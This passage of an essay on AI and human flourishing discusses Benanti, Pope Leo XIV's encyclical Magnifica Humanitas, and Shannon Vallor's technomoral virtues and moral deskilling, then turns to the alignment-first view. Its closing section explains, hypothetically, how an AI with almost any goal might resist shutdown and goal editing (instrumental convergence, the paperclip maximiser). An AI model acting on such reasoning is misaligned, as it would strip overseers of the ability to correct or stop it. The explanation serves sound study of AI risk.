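Benanti puts a lot of weight on the destination but describes it rather briefly. His most openly religious statement comes in a lecture to Italian Catholics, *Intelligenza artificiale e biotecnologie alleate dell'uomo* (2020). He says, "We are made for a salvation that goes beyond", and he thinks shrinking that salvation to fit this world is a problem. He is responding to transhumanism, the hope of using technology to escape the limits of the human condition.

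Later in the lecture, Benanti argues that a person is a mystery, to herself as well as to others, and that data are only traces she leaves behind. He therefore objects to treating the data from a smartwatch as the self-knowledge that Socrates taught people to seek.

He illustrates this with a man who can't decide whether to marry Marta or Maria. In antiquity he would have asked an oracle or the head of his family. After Rousseau he would have consulted his heart. Soon he may ask his digital assistant, which has recorded his pulse and blood sugar at every meeting with each woman, compared them with hundreds of millions of other records, and found that he has a better chance of long-term success with Marta. Benanti objects that the man now treats data as a religious authority. The example also fits the ends-first argument, because the assistant can't estimate the chance of "success" until someone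 has decided what makes a marriage successful. Marta may be the right choice if success means staying together for forty years, but pulse readings are probably little help if it means that each spouse becomes a better person through the other.

Benanti discusses flourishing in similar terms. In *What Can AI Teach Us About Humanity?* he hopes for a new Renaissance in which AI opens creative work to many more people, as photography opened up the visual arts. He warns that the first Renaissance also needed a culture that pushed people to go deeper, and that tools alone won't produce one. In his short 2025 book on whether man is an algorithm, he proposes a "humanist bias". *The dignity of man in the face of machines*, the Pirelli Foundation's review of the book, explains this as a return to the real purpose of progress, a good and conscious life with dignity. It quotes Benanti calling dignity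 "the threshold beyond which human coexistence can no longer regress".

This account is thin. Benanti doesn't rank goods or list virtues in any of these works, and he doesn't explain what flourishing consists in the way Aristotle does. Developers can learn from a threshold what they must never do to people, but it doesn't help them choose between two designs that both stay above it. The care home couldn't work out from anything he says what a family visit is worth.

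Benanti stops there because he wants religious traditions to help humanity decide for itself. He told Navalpotro that Catholics can offer the Church's social doctrine, which consists of questions, "not answers", that aim to protect human dignity and work. This makes his position easier for non-Catholics to accept, but it weakens the ends-first view, because a company might ask itself all his questions and sincerely answer that its product's purpose is to keep people entertained. To explain what is wrong with that answer, Benanti would need to say more about what people are for. Catholic teaching includes a fuller account, which recent popes have applied to AI.

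### From *Antiqua et nova* to *Magnifica Humanitas*

In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. It presents AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. On this account, human intelligence belongs to a person who has a body, lives among others and seeks the truth, while a machine performs tasks. Only people are moral agents, so they are responsible for both the ends they give to AI and the means they choose.

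Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) is dated 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the industrial economy. Like Benanti, Leo XIV asks about the destination: "Toward what goal do we wish to orient ourselves?"

He frames the choice with two building projects from the Bible. The builders of Babel had one language, one technology and one direction, and they wanted to make a name for themselves. Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem, first inspected the ruins, then called the families together, listened to them, and gave each a section of wall. The comparison concerns how people build as well as what they build, so a tower that served a good purpose could still resemble Babel if a few people planned it for everyone else.

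Leo comes closest to stating the ends-first view in paragraph 94. He writes that technological progress is valuable in itself, but that people need to examine "the anthropological vision that guides it and the ends it pursues". An anthropological vision is a view of what a human being is. If technology advances without moral and social progress, people may end up "having more" without "being more", and judging each other by what they produce.

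Ten paragraphs later Leo XIV rejects the idea that AI is morally neutral. He argues that every technical tool embodies priorities through "what it measures, ignores and optimizes", and through how it classifies people. This is close to the secular argument that a designer who measures some results and favours them has already ranked goods. Leo adds that if a system treats some lives as less worthy, or excludes people who then have no way to appeal, its users' good intentions won't fix the fault. So people have to examine the system's design, and the vision of the person in its data and models, as well as its use.

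He makes the point most strongly in an appeal to developers. He tells them that their work can be a way of sharing in God's creation, and that "every design choice reflects a vision of humanity". He asks them to be transparent, to take responsibility towards the communities they affect, and to make sure that what they cultivate is a real good.

"Every" is an exaggeration, since an engineer who changes a file format to save disk space need not have any vision of humanity. The claim is also in some tension with Leo's own account of how AI works. He notes that developers "cultivate" current systems more than they build them, creating a framework in which the intelligence grows, and that nobody fully understands the result. If so, some of a model's behaviour may reflect no one's vision. Benanti's car, which learned to brake late for children, would be an example. The duty that Leo gives to developers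 would then include checking how their systems have come to behave, because developers can cultivate harmful behaviour without intending to.

### Alignment and who chooses the morality

Leo's most distinctive contribution is about alignment in the broad sense of aligning AI with human values, which he also calls the "moralization of machines". In paragraph 107 he writes that a more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few". He says the public must also be able to debate the ethical frameworks behind these systems and judge them by common standards of justice. Without that debate, he warns, the people who control AI will build their own morality into it as an "invisible infrastructure" for everyone else.

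The objection would apply even if a company wrote excellent values into an assistant that a billion people use. If the company changed its mind the next year, or had made a mistake about some group it knew little about, its users would have no means of correcting it. Publishing the values, as Anthropic has done with Claude's constitution, meets part of the Pope's demand because outsiders can read and criticise them, but it doesn't give the critics any power to change them.

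A developer could reply that somebody has to write the training document, and that a billion people can't write it together. In his chapter on the common good, Leo XIV does not propose a vote, but he thinks people who differ in ideology, practice and interest can still reach "a set of basic agreements" through dialogue, and that a shared vision can grow from these. The agreements need not cover everything. People of many faiths might agree that an assistant should not pretend to be human, for example, even if they disagree about what makes a human special.

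Leo comes to this dialogue with some conclusions that no majority could change. Suppose a patient in a country where assisted dying is legal asks a hospital's AI assistant how to apply for it. A public consultation might conclude that the assistant should tell her. But Leo counts euthanasia among the choices that the Church considers gravely wrong because they deny the right to life. He also warns that a consensus can be merely apparent if the population is frightened or manipulated.

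This position is coherent, and most liberal democracies do something similar when they prevent an ordinary vote from overriding basic rights. But it means Leo can't object to fixed moral commitments as such. His complaint against the companies has to be that they have no right to fix commitments for everybody, or that they have fixed the wrong ones. People of any religion or none can make the first complaint, but the second depends on what the Church teaches about the human person.

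### Justice at the drawing board

Leo also wants people to apply the principles of Catholic social teaching before a system exists. In paragraph 109 he writes that social justice is "a condition that must shape their very design from the outset", as well as a goal to protect after deployment. He gives each of five principles a meaning for AI. The care home could use them as follows:

- *The common good* is the set of social conditions that let people and groups reach their fulfilment. For AI, Leo takes it to require exposing new monopolies. The home might ask whether it could still change its supplier in five years' time.
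- *The universal destination of goods* is the principle that the earth's goods are meant for everyone. Leo extends it to data, patents and algorithms. Could a home for poorer residents afford the assistant that does more to encourage visits?
- *Subsidiarity* means that higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families and local groups can do. Residents and their families would help to decide what a visit is worth and could revise the figure later, instead of receiving it from the supplier.
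- *Solidarity* obliges people to recognise the hidden and often exploited workers who sustain AI systems. The home would ask its supplier who labelled the training data, and on what terms.
- *Social justice* requires asking who gets to train models and who is merely subject to them. The designers would need to consult residents with dementia, or someone who can speak for them, before settling what the assistant should do.

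The principles on this list mostly concern who takes part in choosing *k*, the number of staff hours that one visit is worth, and whether those people can change it. None of them gives a value for *k*, but in a home where the manager, the resident and the daughter disagree, guidance on how to choose one may be more useful.

### The person as a project

In paragraph 112, Leo XIV returns to the question of what people are for. He fears an "anti-human vision" in which a full life means having more, reducing weakness, eliminating uncertainty and controlling everything. When efficiency becomes the ultimate measure of value, he writes, people are tempted to see themselves as "a project to be optimized" and to forget that they are persons called to relationship and communion.

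This is a criticism of what is being optimised, so better optimisation would not answer it. A sleep tracker, a productivity app and a dating coach might each improve its measure exactly as the user wishes. Leo worries about a user who has come to see their whole life as something to optimise, and who then finds a friend's illness mainly inconvenient.

He argues instead that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them". People learn compassion when they are weak or see weakness in others, and those who love have to risk grief. He writes that eliminating suffering entirely would also extinguish love and desire. He says that keeping an elderly person company is one of the simple gestures that teach people to value care.

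The obvious objection is that much suffering teaches nobody anything. Malaria kills small children, and their parents would gladly give up any wisdom the loss brings. Leo agrees that relieving suffering is right, and he welcomes technology that does so. But he doesn't say where relieving suffering stops and optimising people begins, which engineers would need to know.

His remarks on artificial companions suggest one way to decide which limitations technology should remove. He allows that simulated affection can be "genuinely helpful", but he sees a danger that a person may gradually lose the desire for human relationships, even if she knows she is talking to a machine. Loneliness hurts, but it also prompts people to seek company. A hearing aid removes a limitation and makes it easier to talk to others, whereas a companion that took away a widow's loneliness and left her alone would remove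 her reason to go out. On this reading, designers should ask what a limitation does in someone's life before they try to remove it.

This test doesn't depend on theology, but it won't settle every case. Some lonely people have nobody left to visit them, and the companion may be the best relief available to them. In the care home, the assistant seems much worse if a resident loses three family visits a week because of it than if the resident never had visitors.

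### Which claims need theological premises

Leo XIV addresses the letter to all people of goodwill as well as to Catholics, so it matters how much of it non-Catholics can accept. A rough test is to remove God from the grounds of each claim and see what support remains.

| Claim | Leo's grounds | Without the theology |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are not morally neutral | They measure, ignore and optimise particular things | Unchanged |
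| A few companies should not choose AI's morality for everyone | Others could neither question nor correct it | Unchanged |
| Private owners should not have sole control of data | God meant the earth's goods for all; many people contribute to data | The second reason remains |
| Every person has equal worth, whatever he or she can do | God wills, creates and loves each person | Needs another foundation |
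| People find their fulfilment in communion with God | Christian faith | Nothing remains |

Most of what he tells developers and governments belongs in the first three rows. *An Encyclical on AI*, a response from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, found that many of the letter's themes resonated with the program's own earlier work on AI and flourishing.

The fourth row is the difficult one. Leo's strongest reason for basing human worth on God's love is that people differ in every ability that might measure their worth. If worth came from the power to reason, a newborn baby or a man with advanced dementia would have less of it than a healthy adult, and a clever enough machine might have more. Worth that comes from being loved by God doesn't vary with ability. A secular reader can answer that equal worth is a moral starting point and needs no foundation. The Universal Declaration of Human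 Rights, which Leo praises, doesn't mention God. Leo thinks that rights without a foundation are fragile, because people in power may one day question them. That is a prediction about politics, and believers have violated rights too. Leo admits this when he recalls John Paul II's call to examine the Church's past tolerance of violence "in the service of truth".

He also takes a middle path. Following Francis, he holds that people can find values that apply to everyone by reasoning seriously about human nature. If so, a non-believer could reach the fourth row. Aristotle had much the same hope, and it meets the same objection in both cases, that what is good for humans does not obviously follow from facts about how they function.

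The last row gives a final end, which Benanti mostly leaves out. In the encyclical, that end is life with God, and Leo quotes Augustine's line that the human heart is restless until it rests in God. For a believer, this explains why entertainment can't be the purpose of a life. It helps much less in choosing between two designs, because two managers who agree completely about the final end could still disagree about how many staff hours to give up for a visit.

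### Did the Pope go far enough?

The economist Daron Acemoglu complained in June 2026 that the Pope should have gone further. Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, has long argued that societies can choose the direction of technology.

In his chapter on AI, Leo XIV calls for strong legal frameworks, independent oversight, limits on the private ownership of data, and a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". He doesn't say which laws he wants or which country should slow down first. He also asks the world to "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from the race for military and commercial dominance and rejecting the assumption that technical power brings a right to govern. Benanti had explained in January 2026 why this would be hard. When Navalpotro asked him about an old proposal for a moratorium, he answered that too much money was at stake and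 that neither China nor the United States could trust the other to stop. Leo condemns the same competition but gives neither country a reason to trust the other.

He answers that this is not the Church's job. Social doctrine, he writes, is not a set of technical solutions and "does not claim to supplant the responsibilities of politics". He cites Paul VI's view that no single response could be valid in every country. Subsidiarity also supports his position, since a pope who drafted AI laws for the whole world would be taking over work that belongs to parliaments. This seems a fair answer to anyone who wanted a draft statute. It is weaker on the arms race, which no single parliament can end. A proposal from someone with no stake in either side might help there.

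Leo anticipates the opposite complaint from engineers, who may find Church principles too general to guide them. "It is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract", he writes, and some of his demands are fairly specific. People whom a system excludes must be able to appeal, and someone must be able to justify each decision, monitor it and remedy any harm. A hospital could quickly check whether its software for ranking patients meets these demands. It would have much more trouble judging whether the software helps people "to become more humane and fraternal", which Leo calls the crucial question for any innovation.

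The principles also don't specify quantities. Suppose a hospital must choose between two systems, and a fifth of its patients are migrants, whose medical records are often incomplete. System X misses 8 urgent cases a month, 6 of them migrants. System Y misses 10, 2 of them migrants. Leo's standards include a preference for the poor and the inclusion of the most vulnerable, and both count against X. But Y misses two more urgent cases a month overall, and it misses 8 among the other patients, compared with 2 under X. The standards don't settle whether the preference justifies Y, or whether it would if Y missed 15.

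No principle in the encyclical answers that question, and probably no general principle could. Under the encyclical's principles, though, the hospital could not choose X simply because 8 is less than 10. Its engineers would also have to go back and ask why migrants' records are incomplete, since a system with better records might miss fewer people in both groups. The hospital would still need doctors, patients and managers with the judgement to decide how many extra missed cases were too many.

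## Which virtues a good life with AI requires

The hospital needs what Aristotle called practical wisdom to judge how many extra missed cases are too many, and the software doesn't supply it. The ends-first view offers only an outline of a good life, so it depends on people of good character to fill in the rest.

Aristotle has another reason to care about virtue. He defines flourishing as virtuous activity, so honesty and courage are part of a good life, just as playing in time is part of playing the piano well. Practising scales is a means to playing well, and a pianist could skip it if a pill did the same job, but no pill could replace playing in time. Someone who got all the benefits of honesty without being honest would still lack part of a good life.

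AI makes this distinction matter in practice. Suppose a busy daughter has an AI assistant write to her mother in the care home every day. The letters are warm and funny, and her mother loves them. If kindness is only a means of making people happy, the assistant has done this better than the daughter would have. On Aristotle's view, the daughter has still lost something, because nobody else can be kind on her behalf. She may also become less kind, since people form virtues by practice.

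### Chess, dinner and what a machine can take over

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explains virtues through practices, which he defines as complex, cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. He counts architecture as a practice, but not bricklaying.

MacIntyre's best-known example is a clever seven-year-old who loves sweets but has no interest in chess. An adult offers the child sweets for playing and more sweets for winning. As *MacIntyre on practices and education* (2015) explains, a child who plays only for the sweets has no reason not to cheat. But the child may come to enjoy things that only chess offers. *Missing the point?* (2026) mentions particular kinds of tactical awareness and strategic imagination. MacIntyre calls these *internal* goods, because people can get them only by taking part in the practice and accepting its standards.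 Sweets, money and fame are *external* goods, which people can get in many other ways.

With a chess program on a phone, the child can win every game and collect all the sweets without learning any chess. The same program could go through the child's mistakes after an honest game, which would help the child gain the internal goods of chess. So a teacher can't tell whether the program is good for the child without knowing what the child is using it to get.

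MacIntyre defines virtues roughly as the qualities people need to achieve internal goods. A chess player needs honesty to admit that she lost because she played badly, and courage to face stronger opponents.

Chess has survived programs that beat every human, probably because hardly anyone needed other people to supply moves for them. Portrait painters are in a worse position. MacIntyre counts both excellent portraits and "the good of a certain kind of life" among the internal goods of painting, but a customer who only wants a picture for the hall can get one from an image generator for almost nothing. Painters can still paint in their spare time, but fewer people will spend years learning to do it well if nobody pays them.

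MacIntyre noticed a more general form of this problem. Angier (2023), in a chapter on *After Virtue*, describes MacIntyre's distinction between practices and institutions, the formal organisations that pursue external goods. Nursing is a practice, and a care home is an institution. Nurses need the home to pay their wages, but its owner may be tempted to buy whichever AI assistant cuts the wage bill.

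Albert Borgmann's *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984) concerns activities at home. He contrasts devices with focal practices. A device supplies something people want and hides how it does so, as central heating supplies warmth. The wood stove it replaced also gave warmth, but someone had to cut the wood and light the fire, and the family gathered around it. A focal practice is a regular activity that demands skill and attention and connects people with each other and with their surroundings. ("Focus" is the Latin word for a hearth.)

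Cooking dinner is one of Borgmann's examples. An AI service could plan a family's meals from their blood tests, order the ingredients and run a machine that cooks each person's favourite dish whenever they like. The food may well be healthier, but the family would no longer have to eat together. When one person cooks for four, the others have to turn up on time and put up with each other's tastes, and a child who peels the carrots badly gradually gets better at it. The family might not notice the loss, because nobody thought of dinner as a way of learning patience.

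Borgmann thought that people feel a loss most clearly when a technology has nearly replaced something they value, as the philosopher Shannon Vallor explains in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. Cooking became a cherished creative practice after the microwave, and treadmills did not stop people running outdoors. Vallor takes this as a reason for hope. It also weakens the case for having designers protect such activities, since people seem able to reclaim them.

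Some people can reclaim tasks like cooking more easily than others. A machine that cooks is a relief after a ten-hour shift. Much kitchen work also used to fall to women and servants who had not chosen it. Cooking is probably much better for people who can skip it when they are tired.

### Vallor's case for character

Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at Edinburgh, wrote the most detailed account of the virtues that new technology calls for, *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). She starts from the claim that people can't foresee what a new technology will do, especially once it combines with others, a problem she calls "acute technosocial opacity". This makes it hard to choose actions by their consequences, which requires forecasts, or to write rules, which requires knowing what kinds of case will come up. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical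 Reviews, she concludes that nothing can replace the flexibility and good judgement of practical wisdom.

For example, a school rule against copying essays from websites wouldn't cover a chatbot that writes a new essay for each pupil. But a teacher who understood what essays are for could see at once that handing in the chatbot's essay defeats the purpose, and that asking it to explain a difficult paragraph may not.

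But rapid change also makes experience go out of date. If people learn practical wisdom by repeating similar decisions and getting feedback, they will have trouble learning it when the decisions change every year. Rules have an advantage here, because a pupil can read them and appeal if a teacher applies them unfairly. The more defensible version of Vallor's claim is that rules need people who can apply them well. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) makes this point about soldiers, whose rules of engagement won't prevent a disaster if nobody has the moral expertise to use them.

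Vallor wants an ethic that people everywhere could share, so she draws on Aristotle, Confucianism and Buddhism. These traditions disagree about the good life. Aristotle admired a proud citizen who claims the honours he deserves, while many Buddhists admire a monk who has given up honours. Vallor therefore looks for agreement about how people *become* good, and finds seven elements in all three traditions. People form habits, understand their relationships, examine themselves and direct their own development. They also learn to notice what matters morally, to judge how to respond, and to extend their concern to the right beings in the right way. Confucians have a lot to say about how duties depend on relationships, such as what a daughter owes her mother that a nurse does not. Vallor's example of extending concern is Buddhist meditation in which people imagine exchanging places with others.

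She then proposes twelve "technomoral" virtues as a starting point. *Shannon Vallor's Technomoral Virtues*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, quotes most of her definitions. In plainer words, with some everyday examples:

- *Honesty* is respect for truth, with the skill to express it well. An honest employee tells her manager that a chatbot wrote the report he is praising.
- *Self-control* means choosing, and ideally wanting, the things that contribute most to flourishing. It helps people to close a video app when they meant to.
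- *Humility* recognises the limits of technical knowledge and gives up the blind faith that new technology always brings mastery.
- *Justice* seeks a fair distribution of technology's benefits and risks, and includes concern for its effects on people's rights and welfare.
- *Courage* is intelligent fear and hope. It rules out panic about AI as well as a refusal to think about the dangers.
- *Empathy* is openness to being moved by other people's feelings, to the point of doing something for them.
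- *Care* means meeting other people's needs personally and skilfully, as the daughter would if she wrote the letters herself.
- *Civility* is more than politeness. It includes deliberating with fellow citizens and defending one's own idea of the good life to people who don't share it.
- *Flexibility* means adjusting what one does, believes and feels when conditions are new or frustrating.
- *Perspective* is the ability to see how one moral fact fits with the rest, such as how a cheap gadget depends on the people who made it.
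- *Magnanimity* is a kind of moral ambition that lets people rise above petty quarrels and lead others.
- *Technomoral wisdom* brings the other eleven together in a person's life.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the list promising but loose. An Aristotelian might say that flexibility and perspective are features of every virtue and so don't belong on the list. The reviewer would add discretion, because everyone now carries a camera, and resolve, the ability to keep one's moral view among people who hold very different ones. The list is also abstract, and Vallor admits that people have never been less certain what honesty looks like. Two people could both endorse honesty and still disagree about whether the daughter should tell her mother who writes the letters.

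The reviewer also doubts that the world will agree on a single set of virtues, because people learn virtues from examples they trust, and communities with shared examples have been breaking up for a century. A shared vocabulary seems more realistic, and the daughter and her brother could at least use it to argue about the letters.

### Moral deskilling

Vallor's other main contribution concerns how people lose virtues. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The word "deskilling" comes from studies of work, such as those of machinists whose skills lost value when factories adopted automated tools. Vallor's argument about soldiers extends it to ethics:

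1. Virtue requires moral skill, although someone can have the skill and not bother to use it.
2. People acquire moral skill by repeated practice.
3. Machines can take over the decisions on which people practise.
4. So machines can weaken people's virtues even if the machines decide well.

The last step sets Vallor's reasoning apart from most criticism of automated weapons, which concerns the civilians they might wrongly kill. She supposes, for the sake of argument, that robots will judge when to fire better than any soldier, without anger or fear. Soldiers would then no longer learn restraint. She says most of us would be sorry if nobody could make beautiful things by hand any more, even if machines made them perfectly, and she thinks losing moral skill would be much worse.

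Armies usually promise that a human will be able to veto the machine's decisions. Vallor replies that the supervisor may be watching hundreds of drones and may have a fraction of a second to decide. More time would not solve the problem, because people learn to recognise a bad decision by making decisions of that kind themselves. The first supervisors could rely on their years as soldiers, but later ones would have spent their whole careers watching a screen.

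The argument also applies to the care home. Vallor (2011), in *Carebots and Caregivers*, asks how care robots would affect the people who give care as well as those who receive it. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains that, in her view, caring includes skills of conversation, touch and empathy that people learn from their patients. She welcomes robots that take over the most exhausting tasks, such as heavy lifting, and leave carers free for the rest. But if the home's AI assistant does all the talking with residents, a new carer may never learn that one of them goes quiet when she is in pain.

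Vallor accepts that whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying so they could do more demanding work. Researchers have measured losses of technical skill, but moral skill is much harder to test.

Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that martial virtues are still crucial in war, citing the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. This is good evidence that soldiers can act well at a distance, but it is less informative about Vallor's worst case, in which the machine chooses the target and there is no pilot.

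Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disagrees with Vallor about the cause of ethical deskilling. He thinks technology is more likely to cause it by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good character. Suppose a hospital lets software fix every nurse's shift to the minute. The nurses may be as compassionate as before, but none of them can stay with a dying patient. They need a rota that gives them time to do so, rather than more practice in compassion.

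Vallor's remedy is to automate only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to use AI elsewhere to improve people's judgement. A system could show soldiers moral features of a situation they had missed, or give them feedback on their past decisions. In a care home, such a system might alert a carer that a resident has hardly eaten since Tuesday, and leave the carer to sit down with the resident and find out why.

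### What *The AI Mirror* changes

*Technology and the Virtues* covered social media, surveillance, robots and human enhancement. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor focuses on systems trained on records of what people have said and done. She compares them to mirrors because they reflect the parts of human life that somebody valued enough to record.

In her earlier book, Vallor worried about a future that changes too fast for rules. In *The AI Mirror*, she also worries that people will let the past decide their future. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in a review of the book, quote her remark that AI is "literally built to conserve the patterns of the past". For example, a firm that trains software on its old hiring decisions may go on hiring the same sort of people. In another review, Jaehoon Lee (2025) considers this her most original claim and explains that she therefore wants people to cultivate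 moral imagination, the ability to picture ways of living that nobody has yet recorded.

Vallor also thinks AI is changing how people see themselves. When she tells an audience that ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, someone often replies, quite seriously, "But so are we." She worries that people who think of themselves as inefficient machines will see little reason to practise courage or compassion.

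Some of the book has dated quickly. Comment's *Seeing AI, Seeing Ourselves* quotes Vallor saying that AI systems "can't think their way out of a paper bag", which is no longer true of the best ones. But moral deskilling is still a risk with capable AI, because the better an assistant writes letters, the more tempting it is to let it write them.

Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, is more optimistic about users. After photographs of fairies fooled Arthur Conan Doyle, people learned what a photograph can prove, and Story expects them to adjust to chatbots too. They probably will stop mistaking chatbots for people, but the daughter is losing practice even though she knows her assistant is a machine.

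A review in Comment criticizes Vallor for not making clear what humans are for, and anyone who puts ends first should take that seriously. Vallor at one point describes humans as machines that make themselves, and soon afterwards cites MacIntyre's very different picture of humans as animals who depend on each other. Without an account of what humans are for, it is unclear what AI could take from them. The reviewer thinks only a religious account will do. That seems too strong, because people can agree that a daughter should be able to comfort her own mother while disagreeing about why. But Vallor would have more trouble with a skill whose value people dispute, such as writing poetry by hand, and there she does need to say more about ends.

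### Designers, users and machines

"Virtuous AI" may mean good character in the people who build it, in the people who use it, or in the system itself. With the letter-writing assistant, a designer shows honesty by reporting that customers have stopped writing their own letters. The daughter shows care by writing to her mother herself. The assistant might show something like tact by leaving out news that would upset the mother.

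AI designers need practice to develop good character. *Character comes from practice* (2024) describes a school that teaches ethics to data scientists through repeated exercises and rarely uses the formal language of virtue ethics. The teachers admit that a school can't produce practical wisdom, but they think it can help people begin to develop it.

*Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) draws on Catholic social teaching and proposes that designers build technology that fosters virtues in its users, on the grounds that such technology is oriented towards the common good. This doesn't quite follow, because a meditation app could make its users more patient while its owner sells their private data.

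An assistant's good character may even cause bad character in its users. *Rituals and Machines* reports a worry that children become rude by talking to voice assistants, which obey them whether or not they are polite. Endless patience would be admirable in a person, but a child might learn more from an assistant that waited for a "please" before responding.

Developers already try to give machines something like virtue. As the Prindle Institute notes, Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". Anthropic also hopes Claude will have practical wisdom.

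*EudAImonia* (Rusnak and Seals, 2025) proposes training language models in virtue by reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a second model replaces the human raters used in RLHF. Developers could write many situations in which honesty conflicts with kindness, have the second model pick the answer a wise person would give, train the first model on those choices, and then test it on situations unlike those it was trained on. This looks circular because the second model must already be able to recognise a wise answer, but the circularity may not be fatal, since children also learn from people who are already wise.

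A system trained in this way could act virtuously without having a virtue, because Rusnak and Seals separate virtuous acts from virtuous character. Even an algorithm that chose at random might save a newborn's life, but nobody would call it kind. Rusnak and Seals define character by inner experience, and note that philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have such experience.

Vallor denies that today's AI systems have virtues. She argues that they feel no pain, joy, fear or love, so an AI tool is "dark inside". Her view fits Aristotle's requirement that a virtuous person choose a good act for its own sake. It is also hard to see how a system that feels no fear could be brave.

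If a virtue is a reliable way of noticing, weighing and acting, a machine might have one without feeling anything. This may be more plausible for honesty than for self-control. A system can reliably avoid misleading people whether or not it feels anything. But Aristotle thought it would be silly to praise the gods for self-control, since they have no bad appetites, and the same seems true of an AI assistant that has none.

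For a hospital, a system's reliability matters more than whether it deserves praise. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives an example of unreliability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, defended leniency toward a remorseful employee as the virtue of mercy under one prompt and dismissal as the virtue of steadfastness under another. A human debater could do the same, and larger models may be steadier. Still, a manager who asked such a model for advice might get an answer that depended on how she phrased the question.

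### Character or circumstances

People are also less consistent than they think. In the 1990s and 2000s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used psychology experiments to argue against virtue ethics. Their argument, known as situationism, is that behaviour depends much more on circumstances than on traits like kindness, so most people don't have the stable character that Aristotle describes.

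One of the experiments, published by John Darley and Daniel Batson in 1973, involved 40 students at a theological seminary. Each student walked to another building to give a short talk and passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in the greatest hurry. Some of the students were on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped.

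Virtue ethicists can answer that true virtue is rare, and that some hurried students did stop. This answer saves Aristotle's theory but makes it less useful to a designer, who has to plan for millions of ordinary people.

A better answer comes from statistics. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal, and found that results on any two tests had an average correlation of only about 0.23. So whether a child cheats in an exam tells us little about whether he will steal coins. But if single tests correlate at *r*, the average of *n* tests correlates with the average of another *n* at

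*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.23 and *n* at 9, this is about 0.73. Children differ quite reliably in how honest they are over many occasions, even though one occasion reveals little. This falls short of Aristotle's standard, since a child who is honest four times out of five doesn't have the virtue of honesty, but it is enough to make character worth cultivating.

Situationism also gives designers more responsibility, because they control many of the circumstances in which people act. If hurry made seminary students walk past a sick man, it probably makes carers less kind too. An assistant that took over their paperwork might make them kinder by leaving them less rushed.

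### Who carries the burden

Talk of virtue can excuse companies too easily. An app may have hundreds of engineers who test which notifications bring people back, and it seems unfair to tell a tired teenager that she needs more self-control. *Rituals and Machines* raises a similar objection to accounts in which individuals acquire virtue by their own deliberate effort. Such accounts risk blaming people for choices they were never fully free to make. Blaming designers may be unfair too, because they work under social and political pressures they don't control.

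The paper favours a Confucian approach, in which people become good by taking part in shared rituals, and proposes building rituals into how people use machines. For example, a care home could make it a custom that staff and residents eat together and that the assistant goes silent during meals, so that no carer would need the willpower to switch it off.

Smith and Bakiner report that Vallor asks for wisdom from engineers, entrepreneurs and policymakers as well as users, though they find little guidance in *The AI Mirror* on how to govern AI. In her essay on superhuman AI, Vallor suggests making tax relief for wealthy companies depend on measures such as health, sustainability and social trust. Such a rule would affect selfish executives as well as virtuous ones.

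But people have to write the rule, decide what counts as social trust and notice when companies get around the rule. They will do this badly without honesty and practical wisdom. So laws can't replace virtue entirely, but they can put more of the burden on the people with the most power. If an owner gives each carer four minutes per resident, an inspector should question that limit before anyone sends the carers for compassion training.

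## The view that alignment must come first

The software that enforces a four-minute limit does what people tell it to do, so an inspector can question the limit and the owner can change it. Many people who work on AI safety fear that more powerful systems won't do what people tell them. They want researchers to solve narrow alignment, which means making a system reliably pursue what someone intends, before taking up the question of what human life is for.

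### Intelligence without good goals

Their fear starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, because he pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. By "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have an enormous amount of it and still have counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, as its only final goal.

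Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily see counting sand as pointless. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Even if he is right, Bostrom's argument holds, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, for example at arranging to have his operations on Tuesdays.

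Aristotle would probably have accepted this much. He distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, and he thinks clever people can be villains.

Bostrom's best-known example of a foolish goal comes from an earlier paper. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* imagines a superintelligence, a mind that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory only went bankrupt, but the paperclip maximiser kills everyone, and nobody can switch it off because it resists.

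Almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to resist being shut down or changed. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make more of them if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to stop people from editing its goal, since its edited self would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same means.

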